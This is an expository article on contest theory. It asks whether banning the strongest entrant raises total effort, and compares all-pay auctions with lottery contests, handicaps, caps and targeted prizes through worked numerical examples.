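# Contest design with unequal entrants: does excluding some participants raise total effort?

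## Contests, ability and effort: the background

A contest is a competition in which entrants spend effort they cannot recover to try to win one or more prizes. For example, architects draw up plans for a single commission, and laboratories race for a single patent. The organiser usually wants a lot of effort from the entrants. One result in contest theory, the part of game theory that deals with such competitions, is that under some rules, banning the strongest entrant raises total effort (the sum of what all entrants put in), even though letting everyone in, especially the ablest, seems the obvious way to increase it.

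Banning the strongest entrant raises total effort only if the others then increase their effort by more than that entrant would have contributed. Whether they were holding back that much depends mostly on how unequal the entrants are and on how effort affects the chance of winning.

### Effort, valuation and equilibrium

Contests differ from other ways of buying work in that everyone spends effort whether or not they win, and the reward depends on how that effort compares with other people's. In an ordinary auction, a losing bidder keeps the money, and a worker on piece rates earns from their own output however well a colleague does. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, use "effort" for whatever entrants spend, whether time, money or manpower. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* uses one model to cover elections, lawsuits, wars,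 lobbying, sport and patent races.

The economist Gordon Tullock, whose 1967 paper helped start this work, saw effort in contests as waste because firms that fight over a monopoly use up money doing so. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* separates that case from the one in which the person running the contest gains from the effort. The equations are the same in both cases, but the aim is to get little effort in the first and a lot in the second.

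An entrant's valuation, $v_i$, is what the prize is worth to that entrant. Write $x_i$ for the entrant's effort and $p_i$ for the chance of winning. An entrant who is indifferent to risk then tries to make this payoff as large as possible:

$$\pi_i = p_i v_i - x_i$$

An entrant who values the prize at 100, spends 20 on effort and has a 30% chance of winning comes out 10 ahead on average. But that chance depends on the rivals' efforts, and their best choices depend in turn on this entrant's effort. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of efforts, one per entrant, such that no entrant could do better by changing only their own. The basic model assumes that entrants choose their efforts at the same time and know how much the others value the prize.

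In a pure equilibrium, each entrant settles on one definite effort. Some contests have no such equilibrium. Suppose two entrants each value a prize at 10, and the higher effort wins for certain. If one chooses 4, the other should choose slightly more than 4, the first should then top that, and so on. Close to 10, the entrant who is behind does better to quit and exert no effort. The leader could then win with an effort just above zero, so the leader should drop back down, and the climb starts again. No pair of fixed efforts is stable. A mixed equilibrium, in which each entrant picks an effort at random with odds that leave the rival no profitable change, can be stable. "Total effort" in such a contest means the average total over many plays.

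Equilibrium models predict whether effort will rise or fall better than they predict how much effort people will make. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that across 30 laboratory experiments on one common kind of contest, people spent on average 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Most predictions about what makes effort rise or fall still held.

### The success function

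A success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each entrant's chance of winning. The usual one is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

where the sum runs over all entrants, and everyone has an equal chance if nobody makes any effort. The number $r$ is the Tullock exponent. It sets how far effort decides the outcome and how far luck does. Take an entrant who puts in three times as much as a single rival:

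| Tullock exponent $r$ | Chance that the entrant with three times the effort wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.6% |
| without limit | 100% |

At $r = 0$ the winner is drawn at random regardless of effort, so a sensible entrant makes none. At $r = 1$ it is a lottery contest, in which an entrant's chance of winning is their share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket. As $r$ grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain. When efforts are close, the exponent must be large to approach that certainty. An entrant who makes 10% more effort than a single rival wins about 62% of the time at $r = 5$ and about 99% at $r = 50$.

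In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review several ways to derive the formula. In one of them, each entrant's performance is effort multiplied by a random luck factor, and the best performance wins. If the luck factor follows one particular probability distribution, the chances of winning match the formula exactly, with a higher $r$ where luck varies less. The lottery contest can also describe a research prize. If each unit of effort gives an entrant one more try at a good idea, and the best idea wins, an entrant's chance of winning is their share of all the tries.

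Two properties follow from the formula and limit where it fits. Doubling everyone's effort changes nobody's chances, and the odds between any two entrants depend only on those two entrants' efforts. An organiser can also rarely do better than guess the value of $r$ in a real contest. A prize for the best score on a precise test is probably close to an all-pay auction, while a jury's taste or luck in the search lowers $r$ towards 1 or below.

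For a pure equilibrium, the formula gives a compact account of how much an entrant will do. With the rivals' efforts fixed, one more unit of effort raises an entrant's chance of winning by about $r\,p_i(1-p_i)/x_i$. That gain is worth $v_i$ times as much to the entrant, and the unit costs 1. An active entrant stops where the two are equal, which gives

$$x_i = r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,v_i$$

an equation that Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, put at the centre of their analysis. Two equal entrants each have a chance of one half, so each makes an effort of $rv/4$. At $r = 1$ they spend half the prize's value between them. At $r = 2$ they spend all of it and expect to gain nothing. Above 2 each would do better to stay out than to follow the equation, so no pure equilibrium of this kind survives and the entrants have to randomise. At $r = 1$ or below the problem never comes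 up: with costs like these, Fu and Wu prove, there is always exactly one pure equilibrium, however unequal the entrants are.

### One number for strength

Entrants differ in how much they want the prize and in how good they are at the task. A theorist can treat these as the same thing, so one number per entrant is enough to represent both.

Suppose a contest has a prize of 1,000 dollars, and a unit of finished work costs an able entrant 20 dollars and a less able one 50 dollars. If the able entrant produces $x$ units and wins with probability $p$, the payoff is $1000\,p - 20x$. Dividing by 20 gives $50\,p - x$. Dividing a payoff by a positive number never changes which choice is best, so this entrant behaves like someone with a unit cost of 1 who values the prize at 50. The less able entrant behaves like someone who values it at 20. The valuation is the number of units of work that the prize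 would pay for. Fu and Wu give the general version, in which each entrant's cost is a common cost curve divided by an ability score, and the ability score takes the place of the valuation.

The trick works only if the entrants' cost curves have the same shape, so it fails when one entrant is quick at first and then tires while the other is slow and steady. Effort must also mean work done, not hours spent. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* models a two-entrant contest in which ability makes each hour more productive, and both entrants put in the same hours however unequal they are. The stronger one still produces more work, so an organiser who wants results should measure work done.

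### The discouragement effect

When a strong entrant faces a weak one, the weak entrant sees little chance of winning and knows that a bit more effort would hardly improve it, so they cut back. The strong entrant sees this and eases off too, because they can win comfortably with less effort. Economists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect.

The same effect appears in the term $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the equation above. The term is largest, at 0.25, when the chance of winning is one half, and it falls to 0.09 when the chance is either 10% or 90%. A near-certain winner and a near-certain loser therefore spend the same small fraction of what the prize is worth to them. According to Sheremeta, laboratory studies of several kinds of contest find evidence of this effect, and Chowdhury and colleagues add that it is stronger for the weaker side.

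Researchers still disagree about how general the discouragement effect is. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the usual claim, that inequality lowers total effort, has no robust theoretical foundation, because the result depends on what the unequal contest is compared with. In a lottery contest between two entrants, total effort is half the harmonic mean of their valuations, or $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. If both value the prize at 25, total effort is 12.5. If one values it at 30 and the other at 20, total effort falls to 12, although the average valuation is the same. But if both start at 20, total effort is 10, and raising one valuation to 30 increases it to 12. The weaker entrant's effort falls from 5 to 4.8, while the stronger entrant's rises from 5 to 7.2.

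This second comparison is closer to the decision about whom to let in, because a ban changes who is present and does not spread a fixed amount of ability more evenly. Discouragement alone is therefore a weak argument for a ban, since total effort can still be higher with the strong entrant present, even if weaker entrants are discouraged.

Drugov and Ryvkin restrict their analysis to contests with a pure equilibrium, which leaves out the all-pay auction. Mealem and Nitzan report that a wider gap between two entrants weakens competition much more in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. The exclusion principle, the result that banning the strongest entrant can raise total effort, comes from the all-pay auction.

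### What the designer wants and what the designer can change

Theorists most often study contests in which the organiser wants to maximise total effort. This goal suits an organiser who benefits from everyone's work, such as a firm whose sales staff compete for a bonus, but many organisers have other goals. A company that picks its next chief executive through a contest, and expects the losing candidates to leave, benefits only from the winner's effort. Fu and Wu write the goal in this case as the winner's expected effort, $\sum_i p_i x_i$, which weights each entrant's effort by their chance of winning.

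Seeking the best single entry is slightly different from seeking the most total effort, because quality depends on luck as well as effort. A sponsor who wants one good design will be satisfied with a lucky idea from someone who worked little. But if each unit of effort is another try at an idea, the quality of the best idea depends on the total number of tries, so the sponsor still wants high total effort even though only one entry will be used.

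Someone who pays people to find flaws in a piece of software wants many separate finds. If two entrants each spend a week on the same flaw, they produce two weeks of effort but only one find. The differences between entrants therefore matter, and the formulas above don't include them. Organisers may also care about suspense, as in sport, or about ensuring that the ablest entrant wins. Banning the strongest entrant defeats that last aim, even if it raises total effort.

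To pursue any of these goals the designer has four main tools:

- The prize, which the designer can enlarge or split. In the basic model, doubling every entrant's valuation doubles every effort, so a bigger prize works but somebody has to pay for it.
- The success function. More exact judging raises $r$, and a random element in the choice of winner lowers it.
- A handicap or a head start, which multiplies an entrant's counted effort by a weight or adds a fixed amount to it.
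- The entry rule, which may leave the contest open to all, cap the number of places, admit only invited entrants or ban particular ones.

Handicaps and entry rules overlap. A handicap that gives an entrant's effort zero weight amounts to a ban, because the entrant has no reason to try. Both also cost the organizer little compared with a bigger prize, which is a good part of their appeal.

A contest needs at least three entrants for exclusion to be a useful question, because excluding one of two lets the other win without effort. When one of three is excluded, the remaining two still compete, but they respond to each other differently. For example, three entrants might value a prize at 50, 20 and 19. In money terms, they compete for 1,000 dollars, and a unit of work costs them 20 dollars, 50 dollars and a little under 53 dollars respectively. While the strongest entrant takes part, the other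 two face a rival who values the prize more than twice as much as they do. Excluding the strongest leaves a nearly even match, but neither remaining entrant would be willing to put in nearly as much effort as the strongest could.

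## Theory: contests that the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, theorists can calculate how much a strong entrant reduces the others' effort, and therefore whether a ban raises total effort. The three entrants from the example above, here called A, B and C, value the prize at 50, 20 and 19. As in the basic model, they all know one another's valuations (complete information). Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, worked out how such unequal entrants behave. Their model explains why few groups lobby for a given political favour, and why those groups spend little relative to its value.

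### How unequal entrants choose their efforts

Suppose first that only A and B compete. As with two equal entrants, no pair of fixed efforts is stable, so both randomise their effort. B's effort never exceeds 20, because anything higher would outweigh the value of the prize to B, even if B were certain to win.

Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* explains why neither A nor B can favour one particular positive effort. If A chose exactly 12 one time in ten, B would never choose slightly less than 12, because slightly more would win noticeably more often for almost the same effort. A could then lower that 12 a little without losing more often. So both spread their efforts smoothly over a range, except that one of them may sometimes make no effort.

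The odds follow from the fact that an entrant who mixes several efforts must expect the same payoff from each, or they would drop the worse ones. A can secure a payoff of nearly 30 by choosing just over 20, so even A's lowest efforts have to earn about that much. A very low effort can do so only if B often makes no effort. B's payoff is zero on those occasions, so every other effort that B uses must also have an average payoff of zero. Write $G_A(x)$ for the chance that A's effort is $x$ or less. For B, this means

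$$20\,G_A(x) - x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G_A(x) = \frac{x}{20}.$$

A is therefore equally likely to choose any effort between 0 and 20. The top effort of 20 wins for certain and leaves A with 30, so all of A's other efforts must earn 30 too:

$$50\,G_B(x) - x = 30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G_B(x) = 0.6 + \frac{x}{50}.$$

At $x = 0$ this equals 0.6, so B makes no effort 60% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to choose any effort up to 20.

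To win, C would have to beat both A and B. An effort of $x$ beats A with probability $x/20$, so even if B made no effort, C's expected winnings would be $19x/20$, which is less than the effort of $x$. C therefore stays out. The same is true of anyone else who values the prize at less than 20, so adding more such entrants would change nothing.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) list every equilibrium of this contest in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. When the three highest valuations differ, so that $v_1 > v_2 > v_3$, there is only one. The strongest entrant chooses effort at random, uniformly between 0 and $v_2$. The second-strongest makes no effort with probability $1 - v_2/v_1$ and otherwise chooses uniformly from the same range. Everyone else makes no effort.

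The strongest entrant's average effort is $v_2/2$. The second averages the same when active, but is active only a fraction $v_2/v_1$ of the time. Total effort is therefore

$$W(v_1, v_2) = \left(1 + \frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)\frac{v_2}{2}.$$

In the example, A's effort averages 10 and B's averages 4, for a total of 14. A's average depends only on B's valuation. If the prize were worth 500 to A, A would still average 10, but B would make no effort 96% of the time and the total would fall to 10.4.

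A wins 80% of the time, so the prize is worth 44 on average to whoever wins it. The entrants spend 14 of that on effort, A keeps the other 30, and B keeps nothing.

### The exclusion principle

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, asked what happens when the person who benefits from the efforts also chooses who may compete. Their example was a politician who collects money from lobbyists and awards a favour to the highest spender. They found that the politician may do best to shut out the lobbyists who want the favour most. This is the exclusion principle. Without the strongest entrant, the second takes the strongest's place and the third takes the second's, so a ban raises total effort when

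$$\left(1 + \frac{v_3}{v_2}\right)\frac{v_3}{2} > \left(1 + \frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)\frac{v_2}{2}.$$

The averages for A, B and C are:

| Who may enter | A (50) | B (20) | C (19) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| B and C only | none | 9.5 | 9.0 | 18.5 |

The ban removes A's 10 units of effort, but B and C together add 14.5, so total effort rises by 4.5. B more than doubles their effort, and C, who made none before, now works almost as hard as B.

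Whether banning A raises total effort depends heavily on C's valuation. If it were 15, B and C would produce a total effort of only 13.1, and the organiser would do better to keep A. The ban raises total effort only if C's valuation is above about 15.7. By comparison, A doesn't have to be very dominant. With B at 20 and C at 19, a ban raises total effort once A's valuation passes about 23.5.

However strong A is, total effort with A present always exceeds half of B's valuation, so the inequality implies that banning A alone cannot raise total effort if C's valuation is less than about 62% of B's. An organiser considering a ban should therefore look at who would be left, especially how close the best two of them are.

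With more entrants, the organiser may want to ban several. Suppose C's valuation is 15 and a fourth entrant's is also 15. Banning A alone produces a total effort of at most 13.1, but banning both A and B leaves two equal entrants whose total effort averages 15, more than the 14 from letting everyone in. The two who compete are always adjacent in the ranking, because for a given leader, total effort rises with the runner-up's valuation.

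Baye and colleagues prove that if two entrants share the highest valuation, total effort equals that valuation in every equilibrium, so no ban can raise it. If B and C instead tie for the second-highest valuation, at 20, banning A always raises total effort, because B and C alone exert 20 on average and A's presence brings the total below that. The gain is about half a unit if A's valuation is 21 and at least 6 if it is 50. This second kind of tie also makes total effort in the open contest harder to predict, because there are infinitely many equilibria. With A at 50, total effort ranges from about 13.5, when B and C behave alike, to 14, when one of them stays out.

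These results assume that A plays the equilibrium strategy. *Exclusion in the all-pay auction* (Fehr and Schmid, 2017) reports a laboratory test in which bans did not raise total effort on average, because the strongest entrants made much more effort than the theory predicts.

### Making the strongest win by a margin

An organiser who bans A collects none of the 30 that A would otherwise keep. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, replied to Baye and colleagues that an organiser who can change how the winner is chosen can collect most of it. Their rule in effect gives everyone except A a head start. A wins only by beating everyone else by at least a set margin, and otherwise the prize goes to the best of the others.

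With a margin just under 30, A's efforts move up by 30 and nothing else changes. A now chooses uniformly between 30 and 50, and averages 40. B still does nothing 60% of the time and averages 4. A still wins 80% of the time. Total effort comes to about 44, which is all the prize is worth on average to its winner, and A's expected gain falls almost to zero. In general the total approaches

$$R^*(v_1, v_2) = v_1 - \frac{v_2}{2} + \frac{v_2^2}{2v_1}.$$

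This always rises with $v_1$, so under the margin rule it never pays to ban the strongest entrant.

Banning an entrant in the middle can still raise total effort. For a fixed $v_1$, the total is lowest when the runner-up's valuation is half of $v_1$, so the organiser wants a runner-up whose valuation is as far from that halfway point as possible. B, at 20, is slightly closer to 25 than C is, and banning B would raise the total from 44.0 to 44.1. If C were much weaker, at 5, banning B would raise the total to about 47.8. Nearly all of that effort would be A's, though, so this suits only an organiser who doesn't need a wide field.

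Gale and Stegeman also describe a blunter rule, under which A gets the prize only for an effort of nearly 50, and otherwise a randomly chosen other entrant gets it. A then makes that effort and the others make none. They set the rule aside for lobbying because a single payment from a certain winner looks like a bribe. An organiser who only wants work done might not mind that the contest is in effect a contract with A.

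### What the organiser must know and promise

The organiser has to identify A to use either the ban or the margin rule. If the organiser bans B by mistake, A and C compete and total effort falls from 14 to 13.1.

To decide on a ban, the organiser also needs a good estimate of everyone's valuation, because a small error about C's can reverse the decision. Gale and Stegeman point out that to use the margin rule, the organiser needs to know only the top two valuations, and in this example those estimates need not be very precise. Each unit of margin up to 30 adds one unit of effort, so a cautious margin of 5 gives a total of 19, more than the 18.5 from a ban. An organiser who overestimates A's valuation and sets the margin at 35 loses most of the benefit, because A can no longer expect to profit from competing and drops out. B and C then compete as they would after a ban, and total effort is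 18.5.

However, the margin requires a scale for effort, whereas an ordinary all-pay auction needs only a ranking, which a judge can often give. A lead of 30 units is easy to interpret when entrants are judged on problems solved or kilometres run, but much harder when they submit designs.

The harder requirement is that the organiser commit to the margin rule. Under this rule, A's effort is always above 30 and B's is at most 20. B wins one contest in five, and the organiser must then give the prize to the person who did less work, possibly much less. Gale and Stegeman assume that the organiser doesn't care who wins, in which case any announced rule is believable. An organiser who plans to use the winning work does care and may want to waive the margin once the entries are in. If A expects that, A has no reason to make the extra effort. A ban avoids this problem because A can't enter.

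Another use of commitment requires less of the organiser. Hirata's *A model of two-stage all-pay auction and the role of commitment* studies two unequal bidders who can bid in either of two periods and can commit to an early bid. A tiny preference for early bids is enough to bring the total close to what an ordinary auction would raise. For A and B that is about 20, since bidding in an ordinary auction stops roughly where B drops out. This is less than half of what the margin rule could raise, but more than the ban raises.

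### Minimum efforts and caps

An organiser can also refuse to award the prize unless someone reaches a minimum effort, which auction theorists call a reserve price. In the example, a minimum of 10 raises total effort from 14 to 15.5 when everyone competes. Banning A would raise it further, as B and C would produce about 18.7 under the same minimum. Once the minimum passes about 18.2, banning A no longer raises total effort. If the minimum is between 20 and 50, only A is willing to meet it, and A exerts exactly that much effort. A minimum of 40 therefore yields 40, and banning A would leave nobody willing to compete.

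The general result is due to Paolo Bertoletti, who shows (2016) that a version of the exclusion principle holds with small reserve prices but fails with large enough ones. In *On the reserve price in all-pay auctions with complete information*, Bertoletti (2006) concludes that the principle depends on a "weak" seller, meaning one with little bargaining power. Politicians who have to award a contract to someone may be in that position, but a sponsor who can keep the prize money is not.

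Unlike bans and margins, a minimum effort risks deterring everyone. If the organiser sets the minimum at 40 and A's valuation turns out to be 35, nobody tries and total effort is zero. The organiser also has to keep the prize if everyone falls short, even if some entries are useful.

Capping effort, rather than excluding entrants, can also raise the total. Che and Gale showed this for political donations, which legislators limit in order to reduce spending. If no entrant may spend more than 9.9, A can no longer outspend B when B spends the limit. Each then has an even chance of winning, which is worth 10 to B, so B is willing to spend 9.9. Both do so every time, and the total is 19.8. C stays out because a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 19 is worth less than 9.9.

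A cap between 10 and 20, however, leaves the total at 14, so an organiser who slightly overestimates B gains nothing. A low enough cap also cuts A's chance of winning from 80% in the open contest to 50%. That is a drawback for anyone who wants the ablest entrant to win, although a ban would be worse.

### Reserving part of the prize for weaker entrants

Dahm (2018), in *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions*, studies a middle option between admitting stronger entrants on equal terms and banning them. The organiser splits the prize money into a main prize open to everyone and a targeted prize open only to weaker entrants. Each entrant makes a single effort. The highest effort overall wins the main prize and the highest effort among the weaker entrants wins the targeted prize, so a weaker entrant can win both. Dahm compares this with the Booker Prize for fiction, which for years was closed to Americans.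 British and Commonwealth novelists competed with everyone for readers and recognition, but also had their own prize.

This differs from an ordinary second prize, which A could win as well. A targeted prize makes A's possible winnings smaller and leaves those of the weaker entrants intact. Dahm's main model has one strong entrant and two equal weaker ones, so put C's valuation at 20, level with B's. If the targeted prize takes a share $\beta$ of the money, the most that A would spend is $50(1-\beta)$, while B and C would each still spend up to 20 to win everything. The two limits are equal at

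$$\hat\beta = \frac{50 - 20}{50} = 0.6.$$

Above 60%, A is the weakest of the three and drops out. B and C then spend 20 between them, exactly as they would after a ban. Below 60%, A stays in and competes for the main prize. B and C compete with each other at low efforts and with A at high ones. Dahm finds that total effort is greatest when the share is roughly at the point where the limits meet. Dahm's formulas give these totals for the example:

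| Rule | Total effort |
|---|---|
| Everyone competes for one prize | 13.5 to 14 |
| A is banned | 20 |
| 30% of the money goes to a targeted prize | about 21 |
| Just under 60% goes to a targeted prize | about 27.8 |
| More than 60% goes to a targeted prize | 20 |

Partial exclusion therefore produces more total effort than full exclusion, and the organiser does not need to set the share exactly. A share half as large as the best one still does better than a ban, and a share that is too large does no worse than a ban. Dahm adds that an organiser who can tell strong entrants from weak ones, but does not know exactly how strong they are, would still get more effort from almost any targeted prize than from an open contest. The organiser also does not have to turn anyone away, which matters where a ban would be illegal or look unfair.

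In theory, the margin rule produces more effort. But with a targeted prize, the organiser can always give the main prize to the best entry and only needs to rank the entries. For most organisers, those advantages seem more important than the extra effort.

With more entrants, a targeted prize can also change who competes. Suppose a fourth entrant is slightly stronger than B and C but far weaker than A, and cannot win the targeted prize. At a share of 60%, the fourth entrant drops out, while A may stay. If A does stay, the organiser gets effort from the strongest and weakest entrants but not from the one in between, which a ban on the strongest cannot achieve.

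### When the organiser is unsure of the valuations

Exclusion can help even when the organiser, unlike in the models above, does not know who is strong. In *Banning bidders from all-pay auctions* (Menicucci, 2006), entrants know one another's valuations, but the organiser does not and cannot tell the entrants apart beforehand. For some kinds of slight uncertainty about the valuations, the organiser still gains by picking two entrants at random and banning the rest.

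For example, suppose each entrant values the prize at 20, but has an independent 1% chance of valuing it at 50 instead. If everyone values it at 20, total effort is 20. If exactly one entrant values it at 50, total effort is at most 14. If two or more do, it is 50, but that is very unlikely. With two entrants, the chance of a single dominant entrant is about 2% and average total effort is 19.9. With ten, the chance is about 9% and the average is 19.6. The average falls because each extra entrant mostly adds to the risk that one dominant entrant discourages the rest.

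The gain is tiny, and it depends on how the valuations are distributed. Bertoletti (2008), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, shows that random bans cannot raise total effort if the valuations are independent draws from one distribution with a monotonic hazard rate. Roughly, this means that among people who value the prize at a given amount or more, the share who value it at barely more than that amount never falls as the amount rises. Bell curves and uniform distributions meet this condition, but a cluster of ordinary entrants with a rare star far above them does not. This argument therefore gives an organiser some reason to limit numbers if they expect a star, but not if they expect a smooth spread of ability. In both papers, the entrants know one another's valuations. *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* reports that when they don't, an organiser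 who wants total effort should ban nobody in the simplest case.

### Several prizes

Many contests award more than one prize, which weakens the case for a ban. If three entrants compete for two equal prizes, banning one entrant guarantees a prize to each of the others, so neither has to try. More generally, a ban can raise total effort only if it leaves more entrants than prizes.

Extra prizes also change how many entrants expect to gain. With a single prize, only the strongest does. Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* that with several identical prizes, as many entrants expect to gain as there are prizes. Banning the strongest therefore removes only one of these entrants.

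Cohen and colleagues mainly study two prizes of different sizes. In one of their examples, two strong entrants value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, while a weak entrant values them at 4 and 2. The weak entrant stays out, so each strong entrant is sure of at least the second prize. The two therefore compete only for the difference of 5, and total effort averages 5. Without the second prize, which the organiser also has to pay for, total effort would average 10.

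Here the organiser would do better to add a third strong entrant than to ban one. When equal entrants outnumber the prizes, they compete until none of them expects to gain. A third strong entrant would therefore raise total effort to 15, the full value of both prizes to the strong entrants.

When the prizes differ in kind, it can also be unclear who the strongest entrant is. Cohen and colleagues imagine employees competing for two promotions, a better-paid one in New York and another in Tel Aviv. Someone who values the New York job slightly less than the others do, but the Tel Aviv job much more, may compete hardest because they would do well with either, and may be the only one who expects to gain. An organiser who excluded the people who most wanted the New York job would leave this person in the contest.

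## Theory: contests in which luck also counts

A can deter C from competing in an all-pay auction because the highest effort always wins. In a lottery contest, where the chance of winning is proportional to effort, C can make a small effort against A and B and still sometimes win. As a result, excluding anyone who would have competed in a lottery contest lowers total effort, however strong that person is, whereas a ban can raise total effort in an all-pay auction.

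### Total effort in a lottery contest

Write $X$ for total effort. At $r = 1$, the equation for an active entrant's effort becomes $x_i = p_i(1-p_i)v_i$. Effort is also the entrant's share of the total, $x_i = p_iX$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $p_i$ gives

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{X}{v_i}.$$

The chances of all the active entrants add up to 1. If there are $k$ of them, then $k - X\sum 1/v_i = 1$, and so

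$$X = \frac{k-1}{\sum 1/v_i},$$

where the sum runs over the active entrants only. Anyone who values the prize at $X$ or less stays out, because a first small unit of effort would raise their chance of winning by about $1/X$ per unit, which is worth no more to them than it costs.

One can find the active entrants by starting with the two highest valuations and working down the list, adding each entrant whose valuation exceeds the total effort of those already included. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives this rule and notes that at least two entrants are always active. In the running example, A and B (who value the prize at 50 and 20) produce a total effort of 14.3. C's valuation of 19 exceeds that, so C joins and the total rises to 16.3. A fourth entrant with a valuation of 15 would stay out.

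| Who may enter | A (50) | B (20) | C (19) | Total, lottery contest | Total, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| A and B only | 10.2 | 4.1 | none | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| A and C only | 10.0 | none | 3.8 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| B and C only | none | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 18.5 |

So the same ban on A raises total effort by 4.5 in the all-pay auction and lowers it by 6.6 in the lottery contest.

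A does discourage the others in the lottery contest. Without A, B's effort rises from 3.0 to 5.0 and C's doubles, but these increases total only 4.4, less than the 11.0 that A contributed. The two contests look fairly similar while A is present, but differ much more once A has gone, because B and C are almost equal, and two equal entrants spend the whole value of the prize in an all-pay auction but only half of it in a lottery contest. The exclusion principle therefore depends at least as much on how hard the remaining entrants compete with each other as on how much A discouraged them.

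### Why every active entrant adds to the total

To prove this, suppose total effort is $X$ in equilibrium, so that the active entrants' chances of winning, $1 - X/v_i$, add up to 1. If the organizer then admits someone whose valuation is above $X$, that person would also have a positive chance at the old total, so the chances would add up to more than 1. Each chance falls as total effort rises, so total effort must rise until the chances add up to 1 again.

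This still holds if the newcomer drives another entrant out. If A valued the prize at 500, A and B alone would produce total effort of 19.2, which is more than C's valuation of 19, so C would give up. Total effort would still be higher than the 16.3 that the three produce when A's valuation is 50. As A's valuation grows without limit, total effort rises towards B's valuation of 20 in the lottery contest but falls towards 10 in the all-pay auction.

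Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, worked out the equilibrium for any number of unequal lobbyists and showed that the exclusion principle does not hold in the lottery contest. Fang also found that spending caps do not raise total effort there, as they can in the all-pay auction. The cap of 9.9 that raises total effort in the all-pay auction lowers it from 16.3 to 15.8 in the lottery contest, because A has to spend less and the others add too little to make up for it.

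Admitting everyone to a lottery contest therefore maximises total effort whatever the entrants' valuations are, so the organiser doesn't need to know who is strong. The gain from each extra entrant shrinks quickly, though. If every entrant values the prize at 20, total effort is 10 with two entrants, 13.3 with three and 18 with ten. The tenth adds only about 0.2, so an organiser who has to spend time or money on every entry might reasonably admit far fewer than ten, but would still have no reason to exclude the strongest.

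### When a lottery contest draws more effort

Suppose the organiser can't exclude anyone but can choose how to pick the winner. With only A and B in the contest, a lottery contest draws more effort than an all-pay auction when

$$\frac{v_1}{v_2} > 1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41,$$

a threshold that Mealem and Nitzan credit to Fang. If B's valuation is 20, the lottery contest does better once A's valuation passes about 48. With A at 30, the lottery contest produces 12 and the all-pay auction 16.7. With A at 100, the lottery contest produces 16.7 and the all-pay auction 12.

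An organiser who can also ban A has three serious options in the running example. An open all-pay auction gives total effort of 14, an open lottery contest gives 16.3, and an all-pay auction without A gives 18.5. The ban produces the most effort here only because C's valuation is so close to B's. If C's valuation were below about 16.8, the open lottery contest would produce more effort than the all-pay auction without A, so adding luck would be a better way to deal with a dominant entrant than a ban.

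### Choosing the exponent

An organiser may also be able to choose an exponent $r$ other than 1. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, gives the examples of changing the number of jurors in a court case and changing the technical limits on racing cars. A teacher marking an essay competition can raise $r$ by spending longer on each essay.

For two entrants, adding up the efforts in a pure equilibrium gives

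$$X = r\,p(1-p)\,(v_1+v_2), \qquad p = \frac{v_1^r}{v_1^r+v_2^r},$$

where $p$ is the stronger entrant's chance of winning. The exponent affects the total in two ways. A higher $r$ makes each unit of effort count for more, which raises $X$ directly. It also moves $p$ further from one half, which shrinks $p(1-p)$. Two equal entrants stay at one half whatever the exponent is, so for them a higher $r$ raises total effort all the way up to 2. For unequal entrants the loss eventually outweighs the gain, and this happens sooner when the gap is wide.

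Nti (2004) found the exponent that maximises total effort in contests with a pure equilibrium, and Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, extended the analysis to higher exponents. If one entrant's valuation is more than about 3.57 times the other's, total effort peaks where $(v_1/v_2)^r$ is about 4.68. The stronger entrant then wins about 82% of the time, and a stronger favourite requires more luck to keep the chance at that level. In Wang's example, one valuation is six times the other and the best exponent is about 0.86, which makes the contest slightly more random than a lottery contest.

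When the gap is narrower, the weaker entrant runs out of profit before the total reaches that peak. This happens at the exponent $\bar r$ that solves

$$\bar r = 1 + \left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^{\bar r},$$

and $\bar r$ is then the organiser's best choice. For A and B it is about 1.30. Beyond that point B would lose by competing every time, so B sometimes stays out. In the equilibrium that Wang constructs for exponents between $\bar r$ and 2, A always makes the same effort and B makes either a fixed effort or none. At $r = 1.5$, for instance, A's effort is 10.6, and B's is 6.7 but only 63% of the time.

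The table gives total effort when B, at 20, faces A alone. The right-hand column makes A six times as strong as B.

| Exponent $r$ | A's valuation is 50 | A's valuation is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.86 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| 1.3 | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| 1.5 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| 2 or more | 14.0 | 11.7 |

In the first three rows, total effort rises as A gets stronger, and in the last three it falls. When A is very strong, adding luck can raise total effort more than banning A does. If A's valuation were 200, the best exponent would be about 0.67, and A and B alone would produce 21.4, more than the 18.5 that B and C produce in an all-pay auction.

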